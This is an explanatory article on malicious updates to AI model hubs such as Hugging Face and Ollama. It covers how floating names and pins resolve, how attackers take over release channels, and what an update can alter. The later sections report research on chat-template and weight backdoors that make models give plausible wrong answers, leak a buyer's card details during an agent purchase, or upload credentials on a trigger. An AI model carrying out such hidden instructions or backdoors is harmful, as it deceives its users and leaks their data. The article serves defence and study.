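# Malicious updates on AI model hubs: how a trusted release channel can turn on its users, and what fixed versions and update policies protect

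## How model hubs name and deliver versions

A model hub is a public website where anyone can publish AI models and other people can download them by name. The largest is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. Another is the Ollama library, whose models people mostly run on their own computers. A malicious update is a harmful new version of a model that users already trust. The publisher, meaning the account or organisation that can upload new versions, first releases clean ones, and people build the model into their programs. Later the publisher, or someone who has taken over the account, uploads a harmful version under the same name. Many programs then download it automatically the next time they load the model.

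Whether a program fetches a new version depends on how it refers to the model. A reference can point to a fixed set of files or to whatever the publisher uploaded last, and the two kinds can look similar in code.

### What a model repository holds

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a history of their changes. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, take up most of the space. A configuration file gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar settings. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, explains that the software builds an empty network from these settings and then loads the trained weights into it. Tokenizer files determine how the software cuts text into the units a model reads. A chat template, a small program stored with the model, turns a conversation into the model's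 input text. Some repositories also include custom Python code for a design that the standard library lacks. This code runs on the user's machine if the user allows it. An update can replace any of these files, and several of them can do harm.

Hugging Face keeps each model's history in Git, a version-control system. Every upload creates a commit, a record of the state of all the files at that moment. Git identifies the commit by a hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters that it computes from the commit's content, so changing even one byte of a file changes the hash. Model weights are too large for Git to handle comfortably, so Git stores a small pointer file in place of each large file, containing that file's SHA-256 hash. The commit hash covers these pointer files, so it also changes whenever the weights change.

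A forty-character commit hash is hard to type and remember, so Git also has readable names. A branch is a name that moves forward with each new commit, and the default branch on Hugging Face is "main". A tag is a label, such as v1.0.0, that the publisher attaches to one commit. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, a branch or tag is stored on the user's disk as a one-line text file containing a commit hash.

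Most other hubs use the same Git terms. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) listed 15 popular model hubs as of July 2024, 12 of which distributed models through Git, either alone or alongside another download method. Hugging Face had about 752,000 models at the time, some eighteen times as many as the next largest hub.

Hugging Face has no official system of version numbers. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and counted 148 naming practices. Publishers who number their versions tend to put the number in the repository name. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. Someone who loads a model may therefore get different weights from the day before under the same name, whereas an update to a software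 package usually comes with a new version number, such as 2.3.2 after 2.3.1.

### One load call, step by step

Take the simplest way to load a model with Transformers, a line such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")`. It gives a publisher (google), a model (gemma-7b) and nothing else. The rest happens out of sight:

1. The library fills in the missing version. The parameter for it is `revision`, and Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* gives its default value as "main".
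2. The client, the part of the software that communicates with the hub, requests metadata for the configuration file on main. The reply contains the hash of the newest commit on that branch, along with the file's size and a hash of its content.
3. The client writes the commit hash into its local file for "main", over the older hash if there was one.
4. The client searches the cache, the folder where it keeps earlier downloads. If a file with the same content hash is there already, the client links the new commit to the existing copy. If not, it downloads the file.
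5. The other files follow in much the same way, and the library builds the network and loads the weights.

Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older release of the client, shows the second, third and fourth steps, and the company's current description of the cache matches them.

Comparing files by content hash saves a lot of traffic. Hugging Face gives the example of EsperBERTo-small, a small language model with two commits in the cache. The 321-megabyte weights are identical in both, so the client stores them once. Only the README differs, and a user who moves from the older commit to the newer one downloads 398 bytes. An update to a chat template or a short Python file would be about as hard to notice, whereas new weights for a large model can take many minutes to download. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the older files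 stay on the disk in case the user needs them again.

A new commit on main is available to everyone at once, with no delay from the delivery network. Such networks normally serve stored copies for a while (24 hours by default on the one Hugging Face uses), but the hub stores files under their content hashes, so a changed file has a new address and the network cannot serve an old copy in its place. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains the reasoning.

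According to a participant in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a March 2026 thread on the company's forum, the library learns the commit hash at the start of a load but uses it mainly to search the cache. If a later file is missing there, the library requests it from the hub under the original name, "main". A user could therefore end up with files from two different commits if the publisher uploads a new version during the load. The function `snapshot_download`, which fetches a whole repository, resolves the name once and keeps to that commit. This is one forum member's reading of the code and not a documented guarantee, though the older source code suggests the same behavior.

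### When the client contacts the hub again

Hugging Face's *Environment variables* states that the download function sends a request to check for a new version even when the latest one is already in the cache. The check therefore happens each time a model is loaded, but not while it is running. A server that loaded its model in March and has run ever since still holds the March files in memory, and changes version when someone restarts it. A fresh container or a newly rented machine has an empty cache, so it gets the newest commit straight away.

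That page describes a client from before version 1.0, and the details have since changed. According to the release notes in Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*, from July 2026, `snapshot_download` now needs a single network call for a commit already in the cache, instead of one per file. That call resolves the branch or tag to a commit hash, so a new version on main still arrives at the next load.

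Users can switch the check off by setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1. The client then sends nothing to the hub, reads only from the cache and raises an error if the cache lacks a file. Hugging Face suggests this for slow networks and for people who do not need the latest version. It is a crude safeguard because the machine stays on whichever commit it fetched last, good or bad, and somebody must first go online to fill the cache.

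A bad connection can have a similar effect by accident. If the metadata request gets no reply within the default limit of ten seconds, the client uses the files it has already stored. Two machines running the same program at the same time may then load different versions. In the older source code, Hugging Face also lists being unable to find the repository as a reason to use stored files. If current clients behave the same way, removing a malicious model from the hub would not by itself stop machines that had already stored it from loading it.

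### The same call with a branch, a tag and a commit hash

The `revision` parameter accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash. For any branch, the client sends the name to the hub and receives the newest commit on that branch. Setting `revision="main"` changes nothing, since `main` is the default.

Tags are more misleading than branches because programmers generally expect v1.0.0 to mean the same files forever. Most publishers probably leave their tags alone, but the client library has offered functions to create and delete tags for years (they appear in Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 0.11.0*). A publisher can therefore move v1.0.0 by deleting it and creating it again on another commit. When a user's client next downloads by that tag name, it fetches the new commit and overwrites the stored hash for the tag, as it does for a branch.

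If the revision is a full commit hash of 40 hexadecimal characters and the cache holds the file for that commit, the client returns the file without contacting the hub. If the cache does not hold it, the client requests only that commit. The publisher cannot publish new files under the old hash, because new files produce a new hash. Git often displays only the first seven or so characters of a hash, but the client sends a shortened hash to the hub for resolution like any other name.

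| Version given in the call | What the client does if the files are already in the cache | Can the call return different files tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Requests the newest commit on "main" | Yes, after any upload to main |
| A branch name | Requests the newest commit on that branch | Yes, after any upload to the branch |
| A tag | Requests the commit that the tag now points to | Yes, if the publisher moves the tag |
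| A full commit hash | Reads the files from disk | No |

The first two rows are floating channels, which are names that the publisher can point to a new version at any time. A tag is a floating channel, although it usually keeps pointing to the same version. The last row is a fixed version, or pin. Pinning also has limits, the most obvious being that a user who pins a bad version keeps getting that version.

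Most recorded malicious updates involve software packages, which are versioned somewhat differently from models. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, do not let a publisher replace the files of a numbered release. An attacker there has to publish a release with a new number, which reaches users whose projects accept a range of versions or take the newest. On Hugging Face, the attacker needs no new number, and the ordinary load call accepts any version.

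### Ollama and hosted services

Ollama is a program for running models locally. Its model names look like `llama3:70b`, with the model before the colon and a tag after it. According to its source code documentation, a full name consists of a host, namespace, model and tag, and Ollama supplies defaults for any part the user leaves out. The default tag is `latest`, so typing `llama3` requests `llama3:latest` from Ollama's own library. A longer tag such as `3b-q8_0` indicates the model's size and how far its publisher has compressed the weights. Even a tag this detailed only describes a variant, and the publisher can upload new files under the same tag.

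Ollama's equivalent of the commit hash is a digest computed from each model's contents. The command that lists the models on a machine shows the first characters of the digest, so a user can record them and compare them after an update to detect whether a tag has moved. But the name format in that documentation has four fields, none of them for a digest, so users cannot request an exact version by digest as they can by commit hash on Hugging Face.

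In another respect, Ollama exposes users less. On the command line, `ollama run` downloads a model only if the machine has no copy. An existing copy stays the same until a person or script runs `ollama pull`, even if the model's name now points to a newer version. Newly set up machines get the newest files, as they do with Hugging Face.

Hosted services, where a company runs the model and customers send it text over the internet, also have floating names. OpenAI sold GPT-4o under the plain name `gpt-4o`, which it moved from one dated version to the next, and under dated names such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A dated name is more like a tag than a hash, because customers never receive the files to compute a hash from and must rely on the company to leave that version unchanged. But only the company can change which model a name refers to, so the attack in its usual form applies to open hubs, where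 any account can gain a following and then publish a malicious update.

### Why floating channels exist

Floating channels exist because new models often have faults, many of them small. A wrong line in a chat template can make a good model answer badly, and a setting that fails to mark the end of a reply can make it ramble. When the publisher uploads a corrected file to main, everyone who loads the model by name gets it at the next start, including people who never knew about the fault. Security fixes reach users the same way. If the publisher fixes a security hole in a model's custom code, users on main stop running the faulty code when they next load the model, while users on a fixed commit keep running it until they notice and update. Hugging Face plainly expects people to work this way, since it describes one of its download modes as "optimized for regularly pulling the latest version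 of a repository".

The case for automatic updates is strongest for program code, because security holes need prompt repair. But custom code is also where a malicious update can do the most immediate damage. Hugging Face advises users to load custom models from a specific commit hash, in case the code has changed. Weights seldom need urgent security fixes, and new weights can change a model's answers throughout, which would invalidate any tests the user ran on the old ones.

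Not all practitioners pin models routinely. Baseten, a company that hosts models for other businesses, always recommends fixed versions for Python packages, but its *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* says pinning is not always necessary for models. The company recommends a pin or a private copy if the model uses custom code, if the user is measuring a model's performance, or if the application's security rules require it. This vendor's rule of thumb leaves many ordinary users on main.

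A team that pins a model to a fixed commit can still learn about corrections through Hugging Face's webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to the team's own systems when a repository changes. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* presents webhooks as a way for teams to react in real time. Someone on the team then decides whether to install the new version.

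## How an attacker comes to control a trusted release channel

An attacker who can upload to a trusted model's repository can put any files on the main branch, move tags, rewrite the model card (the repository's description page) and delete the repository. None of this requires a security hole in the hub, because accounts with upload access are meant to publish new versions.

An attacker cannot change files that a user has already downloaded, so an attack depends on the user's system downloading files again, for example after a restart, on a new machine or in a deliberate update.

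Most attackers caught on model hubs in 2026 seem to have wanted money. Their repositories contained programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets or mined cryptocurrency on other people's graphics cards. Mining does not always pay well. The main wallet behind one campaign, which the company Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026, had received about $5,000, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). A trusted name is probably worth more to someone who wants lasting access to a particular company's servers or wants to plant a backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that is trained into the weights and appears only on a chosen trigger.

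### Four routes to the same power

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe three ways a model's custom code can harm its users: a malicious copy of a good model, a hijacked account, and tampering with files in storage or on their way to the user. Of these, only the hijacked account leads to a malicious update in the sense used here, because a malicious copy has a new name that nobody relies on yet and tampering bypasses the publisher. Three other routes also lead to malicious updates, and they differ in which trust signals they leave intact, meaning the things a careful user might check before relying on a model.

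| Route | Trust signals that survive | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher earns trust and then turns | All, and all are genuine | Outsiders who compare the new files with the old |
| A thief takes over the account | All | The real owner, as well as outsiders |
| A stranger registers a deleted account's name | The name, and every program or tutorial that mentions it | Users whose loads failed in between, if any did |
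| An honest publisher accepts a harmful contribution | All, and the publisher really is honest | The publisher, and anyone who reads the proposed change |

### A publisher who turns

An attacker who is the publisher does not need to break in. The attacker opens an account, uploads a useful model, answers questions, fixes faults and waits for others to build on it. A publisher may also start out honest and change later, or sell the account to someone with other plans. In each case, there is no honest owner to raise the alarm. The npm package postmark-mcp is a recorded case of this in ordinary software. The Mir2k campaign on Hugging Face partly fits this pattern. Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that its operator first hid a program in the model files, then armed it with a later update.

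### A stolen account

An attacker can skip the months of honest work by stealing the account of someone who has done it. Either the password or an access token, a string of characters that lets a program upload on the account's behalf, is enough. Attackers released malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, through a maintainer's account. If an organisation has thirty members who can all upload, an attacker could gain upload access by compromising any one of their laptops.

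Siddiq and colleagues point out that users are more willing to allow custom code from a source they trust, so an attacker who hijacks an account gains that trust as well as the account's audience. But the real owner may notice a commit that nobody on the team made, and can warn users through other channels even after losing access. The hijacker therefore has reason to act quickly, while a publisher who turns malicious can choose when to release the harmful update.

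An attacker who breaks into the hub itself might not need to take over individual accounts. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that someone using an AI agent had attacked the company (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*).

### A deleted name, registered again

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that after a publisher deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new holder can then create a repository with the old model's name, and programs that still contain the old reference will load the new holder's files. Both researchers work for Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

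After a deletion, the old address usually returns a 404 ("not found") error, so programs fail and somebody has to investigate. If the error later goes away by itself, an attentive user may wonder why.

An attacker can take over a model's old name after its owner transfers the model to another account. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address, so existing programs keep working and few people update them. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model there with the same name, the redirect stops and those programs fetch the stranger's model, with no interruption for users to notice.

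Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run Hugging Face models and marks those it has verified as deployable. Several of the verified models belonged to publishers who no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and had Vertex AI deploy it. They got into the model's container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

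The recreated model on Hugging Face had no likes, which might have made a person who opened its page suspicious, but a program that loads a model by name never opens the page. Unit 42 searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names were free to take. Kaggle, Google's site for data science, also offered several such models.

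Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers but not people who load the model directly from Hugging Face, and Unit 42 wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Hugging Face's current rules on names are hard to establish from outside the company. A participant in its forum thread *How to change your username* looked for an explanation of how renaming an organisation works and found only uncertain information.

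GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has a similar weakness. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, after an organisation changes its name, anyone can take the old name and create repositories that override the redirects. But GitHub permanently retires the old name of any public container image (a packaged program ready to run) with more than 5,000 downloads. A model hub could apply the same rule to popular models, which would mainly inconvenience people who want an old name for honest reasons.

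### A harmful contribution to an honest repository

Anyone can propose a change to a public model on Hugging Face by opening a pull request, which the publisher accepts or rejects. An attacker who gets a harmful pull request accepted can change the model without access to the publisher's account.

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an official tool could have helped such an attacker. Many models were then stored in Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened. Hugging Face had developed a safer format, Safetensors, which holds only the weights, and ran a service to convert older models. A user could enter the name of any model, including one they didn't own, and an official bot, SFconvertbot, would send the converted file to the publisher as a pull request.

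The service had to open a Pickle file to convert it, and opening the file ran any code inside. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the researchers submitted a model and got its code to run on the service. That code could almost certainly read the bot's access token, and the researchers confirmed that it could send data to an outside server. An attacker could have taken the token and proposed changes to any public model under the bot's name. The researchers did not take the token, and they alerted Hugging Face before publishing. They also found, on a test copy of the setup, that an attacker could alter the running service to tamper with every model that later users converted.

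The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google had accepted only one pull request for one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, and that request came from the bot. Google had turned down another that only changed the README. A publisher can read a README change in a minute, but nobody can read a change to millions of weights, so publishers had to rely on the bot's reputation. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model. The study demonstrates a weakness in the service as it was in 2024 and does not record an attack.

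### What a clean history proves

People take a long run of clean releases as a sign that the publisher is honest, but the strength of that sign depends on what a dishonest publisher would have done in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of publishers are honest, 4% are impatient attackers who attack at each release with probability one half, and 1% are patient attackers who publish only clean versions for now. A user has seen ten releases from one publisher, all clean.

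An honest publisher produces that record with certainty, and so does a patient attacker. An impatient one produces it with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's starting share by these probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. After n clean releases, the chance that the publisher is a patient attacker is

P(patient) = 0.01 / (0.95 + 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5^n)

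| Clean releases seen | Honest | Patient attacker | Impatient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.00% | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| 1 | 96.94% | 1.02% | 2.04% |
| 3 | 98.45% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 98.95% | 1.04% | 0.004% |

A record of ten clean releases cuts the total share of attackers from 5% to about 1%, and the chance that an impatient attacker strikes at the next release from 2% to about 0.002%. But the odds that a publisher is honest rather than a patient attacker stay at 95 to 1, and would be the same after ten thousand clean releases. The share of patient attackers even rises slightly, because the record rules out nearly all the impatient ones.

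This result assumes that patient attackers never strike early. If each had a 1% chance of striking at every release, a hundred clean releases would reduce their share of publishers from 1% to about 0.4%, so a long history would help, but slowly. An attacker who waits for a large audience is harder to catch this way, because a clean record with 200 users is no evidence of what the publisher will do with 200,000. The starting share of 1% is also a guess, and counting patient attackers would be very difficult because they look like other publishers until they strike.

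A record of clean releases is evidence about the publisher's intentions, but three of the four routes to control do not depend on those intentions. Ten good releases do not make the publisher's password harder to steal, and if they bring in more users, they make it a more attractive target.

### Reputation in economics

The same pattern appears in an economic model of price wars. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) analysed a monopolist, such as a chain store with branches in many towns, that faces a series of possible rivals. A "strong" monopolist likes to fight rivals. A "weak" one loses 1 by fighting, gets 0 by giving way and gets more than 1 if the rival stays out. The rivals do not know which kind they face, but each can see how the monopolist treated earlier ones.

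A weak monopolist gives way in a single encounter but does better to fight in a long series, because giving way even once exposes its weakness and invites every later rival in. In the paper's worked example, the rivals start with a 10% belief that the monopolist is strong, and a rival gains half a unit by entering against one that gives way and loses half a unit against one that fights. The weak monopolist would then fight any challenger until only four encounters remain, whether the series has ten of them or a thousand. The rivals' belief stays at 10% during that whole stretch, because both kinds of monopolist would act alike.

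A patient attacker resembles the weak monopolist, acting like an honest publisher for as long as it gains more from keeping a good reputation than from exploiting it. The comparison is imperfect because the monopolist's series has a known end, whereas an attacker decides which release will be the last honest one, so users cannot tell when to become careful. The monopolist also profits from its reputation in every round, while an attacker who gives away a free model may earn nothing until the attack and must keep working on the model in the meantime. Patient attackers are therefore probably rarer on hubs than the theory alone suggests.

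Computer scientists who study reputation systems call this behavior an on-off attack. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, gives a notation in which ten good acts followed by one bad one would be a 10G-1B attack. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) ranks it among the hardest attacks to detect. Both papers assume that the attacker can return to good conduct and regain trust under the same name. A model hub normally removes the repository once the attack is discovered, so the attacker can use each name for only one attack.

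But an attacker can easily abandon a ruined identity for a new one. This is known as whitewashing, and it is common on Hugging Face. After the hub removed the first accounts in the Pluto Security case, 19 new malicious repositories appeared within days. In November 2026 another attacker came back under a new name five hours after publishing a fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Losing a reputation hardly punishes attackers like these, because they never had one.

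### Attackers who fake trust instead of earning it

Many attackers impersonate a trusted publisher instead of earning trust through honest work. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a password stealer in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released in April that removes personal details from text. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added instructions to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, enough for first place on the hub's trending list.

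HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and the likes are good evidence for that. Of the 667 accounts that left them, 657 had names in one of two patterns: a first and last name followed by three digits, or an adjective and noun followed by four digits. The evidence on the downloads is less direct, but a quarter of a million in 18 hours is hard to believe for an unknown publisher. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

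The script took its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it did at any time without uploading a new version. The program it installed collected saved passwords, session cookies and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers, among other things. If a victim also publishes models or packages, the attacker could take over those accounts and use them to publish malicious updates, so that a repository with faked trust leads to a malicious update in another.

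Download counts are easy to inflate because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün notes. The most popular repository in the Pluto Security case contained no model but reached 28,412 downloads, a figure the researchers warned against reading as the number of infected servers. A fake Qwen2 model that stayed online for three days in March 2026 had 108 downloads, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). That may be closer to what a stranger's upload attracts when nobody inflates the count.

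Likes are not much better. They resemble the stars users give projects on GitHub, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that fake-star campaigns had been growing since 2022 and surged in 2024. Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, so the average count is still roughly right, but some of the projects that received them reached GitHub's trending page. Other attackers rely on volume, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reported one such campaign in December.

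None of the malicious hub repositories described here began with a period of honest work, which suggests that building trust first is still unusual in attacks through models. An attacker can fake popularity in hours and do it again after every removal. But fake popularity mainly attracts people who are looking for a model at the time, and each of them still has to choose the fake. An update to a model with real users reaches programs that already load it by name, some of which have permission to run its custom code.

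## What a malicious model update can change

The harm an update can do depends on which files the attacker changes. Code that runs while a model loads can do anything the user's own programs can do on that machine, such as copying passwords or installing other software. Changes to the chat template or weights affect only the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. That may matter little in a chat window, but a great deal if the model can run commands or make purchases. In nearly every case the model still loads and answers as before, so a user would have to look at the files to notice anything.

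| Changed part | What a harmful version can do | Permission it needs | What a comparison with the previous version shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file in Pickle format | Run any program while the file loads | None, unless the loader is restricted | New function calls, if the user lists them with a special tool |
| Custom code | Run any program | The user's consent to run the repository's code | The changed lines |
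| Configuration | Select other code, or alter settings | The same consent, if it selects code | The changed lines |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to the model's input | None | The changed lines, which the user may first have to extract from a larger file |
| Weights | Change the model's answers, always or only on a trigger | None | Different numbers almost everywhere, as after honest retraining |
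| Compressed copy of the weights | The same as changed weights | None | The same, and the uncompressed model may look clean |

### Weight files that can run code

A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python runs them one by one when it opens the file. One kind of instruction imports a function installed on the machine, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to rebuild its arrays of weights. A malicious file can use them to call a function that runs system commands, and then rebuild a model that works normally. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face use this format.

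PyTorch, the main library for building models, now opens Pickle files by default with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. This stops the simple attack, but it also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only Pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the restricted loader would block. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, turn the restriction off so that their models will load. The loader doesn't protect people who use such a library, and they may not know it.

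Pickle is still common, though how common depends on which models are counted. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained Pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with such files had grown from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years. But about 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads went to repositories that also offered a safer format, so people probably opened far fewer Pickle files than the total suggests. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The 44.9% figure includes models of every age, so the two percentages don't show a decline. The lower share among new repositories suggests that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats,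 while many older models, which have had longer to gain users, keep their Pickle files.

A user can compare two Pickle files with Fickling, a tool that lists a file's instructions without running them. Legitimate retraining changes the weights but normally not the list of functions, so a new function in an update is a reason to investigate.

### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file, the safer alternative to Pickle since 2022, contains only the weights and a header with each array's name and shape. Opening one therefore cannot run the publisher's code unless the software that reads it has a fault. Independent auditors have examined that software.

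The safetensors format does not restrict what the weights make a model do, so a safetensors file can contain backdoored weights. The format also covers only one kind of file, so a repository with safetensors weights can still contain harmful Python code or a harmful chat template. An update could also replace the safetensors file with a Pickle file. Users of Transformers can guard against this by setting `use_safetensors=True`, which makes the load fail if the safetensors file is missing.

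GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on home computers, also stores data rather than Python instructions, so Qin and colleagues class it with safetensors. But a GGUF file normally includes the model's chat template, which is a limited kind of program. The Mir2k campaign also spread through GGUF models, so a GGUF label on a repository doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

### Custom code and the configuration that selects it

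Transformers users allow custom code by setting `trust_remote_code=True` in the load call. Siddiq and colleagues counted about 46,000 repositories containing such code across five model hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) contained it. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on the two smallest hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, contained it. They identified the repositories by tags and file names, so some of these models may also load without the custom code.

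Only a small minority of models include custom code, but some are famous, such as DeepSeek-R1, and new designs tend to come with it. Publishers created 4,898 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.

Updates are a weak point because the permission to run a model's code stays in the user's program. Someone may read the code carefully in January, decide it is harmless and write `trust_remote_code=True`. If the program follows the main branch, the same line also allows whatever code the publisher uploads in June. The user sees no new prompt, and the model loads as before. Developers do not always understand what they have allowed. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, some believed that the setting only let the library read metadata, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version.

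Comparing an update with the previous version works well for Python files that run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues traced which files could run during loading and found 67,009, fewer than two per repository on average. A person who knows Python can usually read the changes to one or two files. The comparison can still miss a change if the code downloads other files while it runs, because those files may change while the repository's own code stays the same. Bandit, a tool that searches Python programs for risky patterns, produced 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from Hugging Face in the custom code on that hub. These warnings indicate weaknesses, not attacks. A separate search for the signatures of known malware mostly matched harmless things, such as a file format for 3D graphics.

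The configuration file can decide which code runs. On Hugging Face, it may contain an `auto_map` entry, which names the Python file and class that Transformers should use to build the model. That file can be in another repository, so an attacker could change which code runs by editing one line of configuration, without changing any Python file in the model's own repository. The edit is easy to see in a diff, but a reviewer who looks only at `.py` files would miss it.

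This also creates a risk for people who give the permission without needing it. For example, a user might load a model with a standard design using `trust_remote_code=True`, copied from a tutorial. The setting has no effect at first because the model has no custom code. A later update can add a Python file and an `auto_map` entry, and Transformers may then run that file instead of its built-in code. Without the setting, the library would still use its built-in code.

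### The chat template

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops, and the software evaluates the template each time it prepares a conversation for the model. An attacker can make the template insert an instruction ahead of everything else whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user sees neither the condition nor the instruction. If the phrase is absent, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template.

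Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works. They took 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (weights), and changed nothing but the template. Each model then answered questions under four conditions, with the clean or the altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. In one experiment the hidden instruction asked for answers that were plausible but wrong:

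- With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly.
- With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy moved by an average of 1.7 percentage points.
- With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader who did not already know the correct one would have had little reason to doubt them.

In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to put the attacker's web address in replies. The models did so in 90% of cases when the address had to appear openly, 81% when it had to be in a part of the reply that a web page would not display, and 67% when it had to be encoded. No model produced the address unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

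Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the 18 models on four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. Similar rates are expected because each engine evaluates the same template and passes the same text to the model.

The harm is greater if the model can take actions. The researchers gave an altered model to browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the payment page, it sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases, but a third did so in only 19%, partly because it often ran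 out of space for its reasoning before acting.

Two of the four researchers work for Pillar Security, a company with a commercial interest in such threats, but other researchers have found much the same weakness. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places its instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the operator's instructions.

A template runs without the user's permission, because a chat model cannot work properly without one. It should not be able to read files or start programs, but a fault in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, allowed this until its maintainers fixed it in 2024. The attack that Fogel and colleagues tested does not depend on such a fault, so it works on fully updated software. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered models.

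Reading the template would expose the change. The researchers added fewer than ten lines, which a line-by-line comparison with the original shows at once. In an ordinary Hugging Face repository, the template is a text file or part of one, so the comparison takes seconds. In a GGUF file, the template is stored with gigabytes of weights, and the hub's history shows only that the file's hash has changed, so the user has to extract the template from both versions before comparing them.

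In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face used only 3,130 different templates, so an unfamiliar template is worth inspecting. However, many companies edit templates for legitimate reasons, and a comparison against known templates would flag their changes too.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model's weights can contain a backdoor even when all the code in the repository is harmless. To plant one, an attacker trains the model on some examples that pair a trigger with the harmful behavior and others that show normal behavior without the trigger.

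In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models that write and run code. They trained the models to respond to a short comment in a program they were working on by giving a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The training used 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the comment. In tests on 100 new situations that contained the comment, all three models gave the command every time.

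The study mainly tested whether the backdoor survives when a company trains the model further for its own purposes. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples cut the success rate to between 7% and 20%, and a later stage of reinforcement learning barely changed it. But when the researchers prepared the backdoor to withstand further training, it still worked in 74% of triggered cases on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and in 76% after reinforcement learning. These rates apply to companies that adapt a model before using it, while anyone who runs the newest version unchanged gets the backdoor at full strength.

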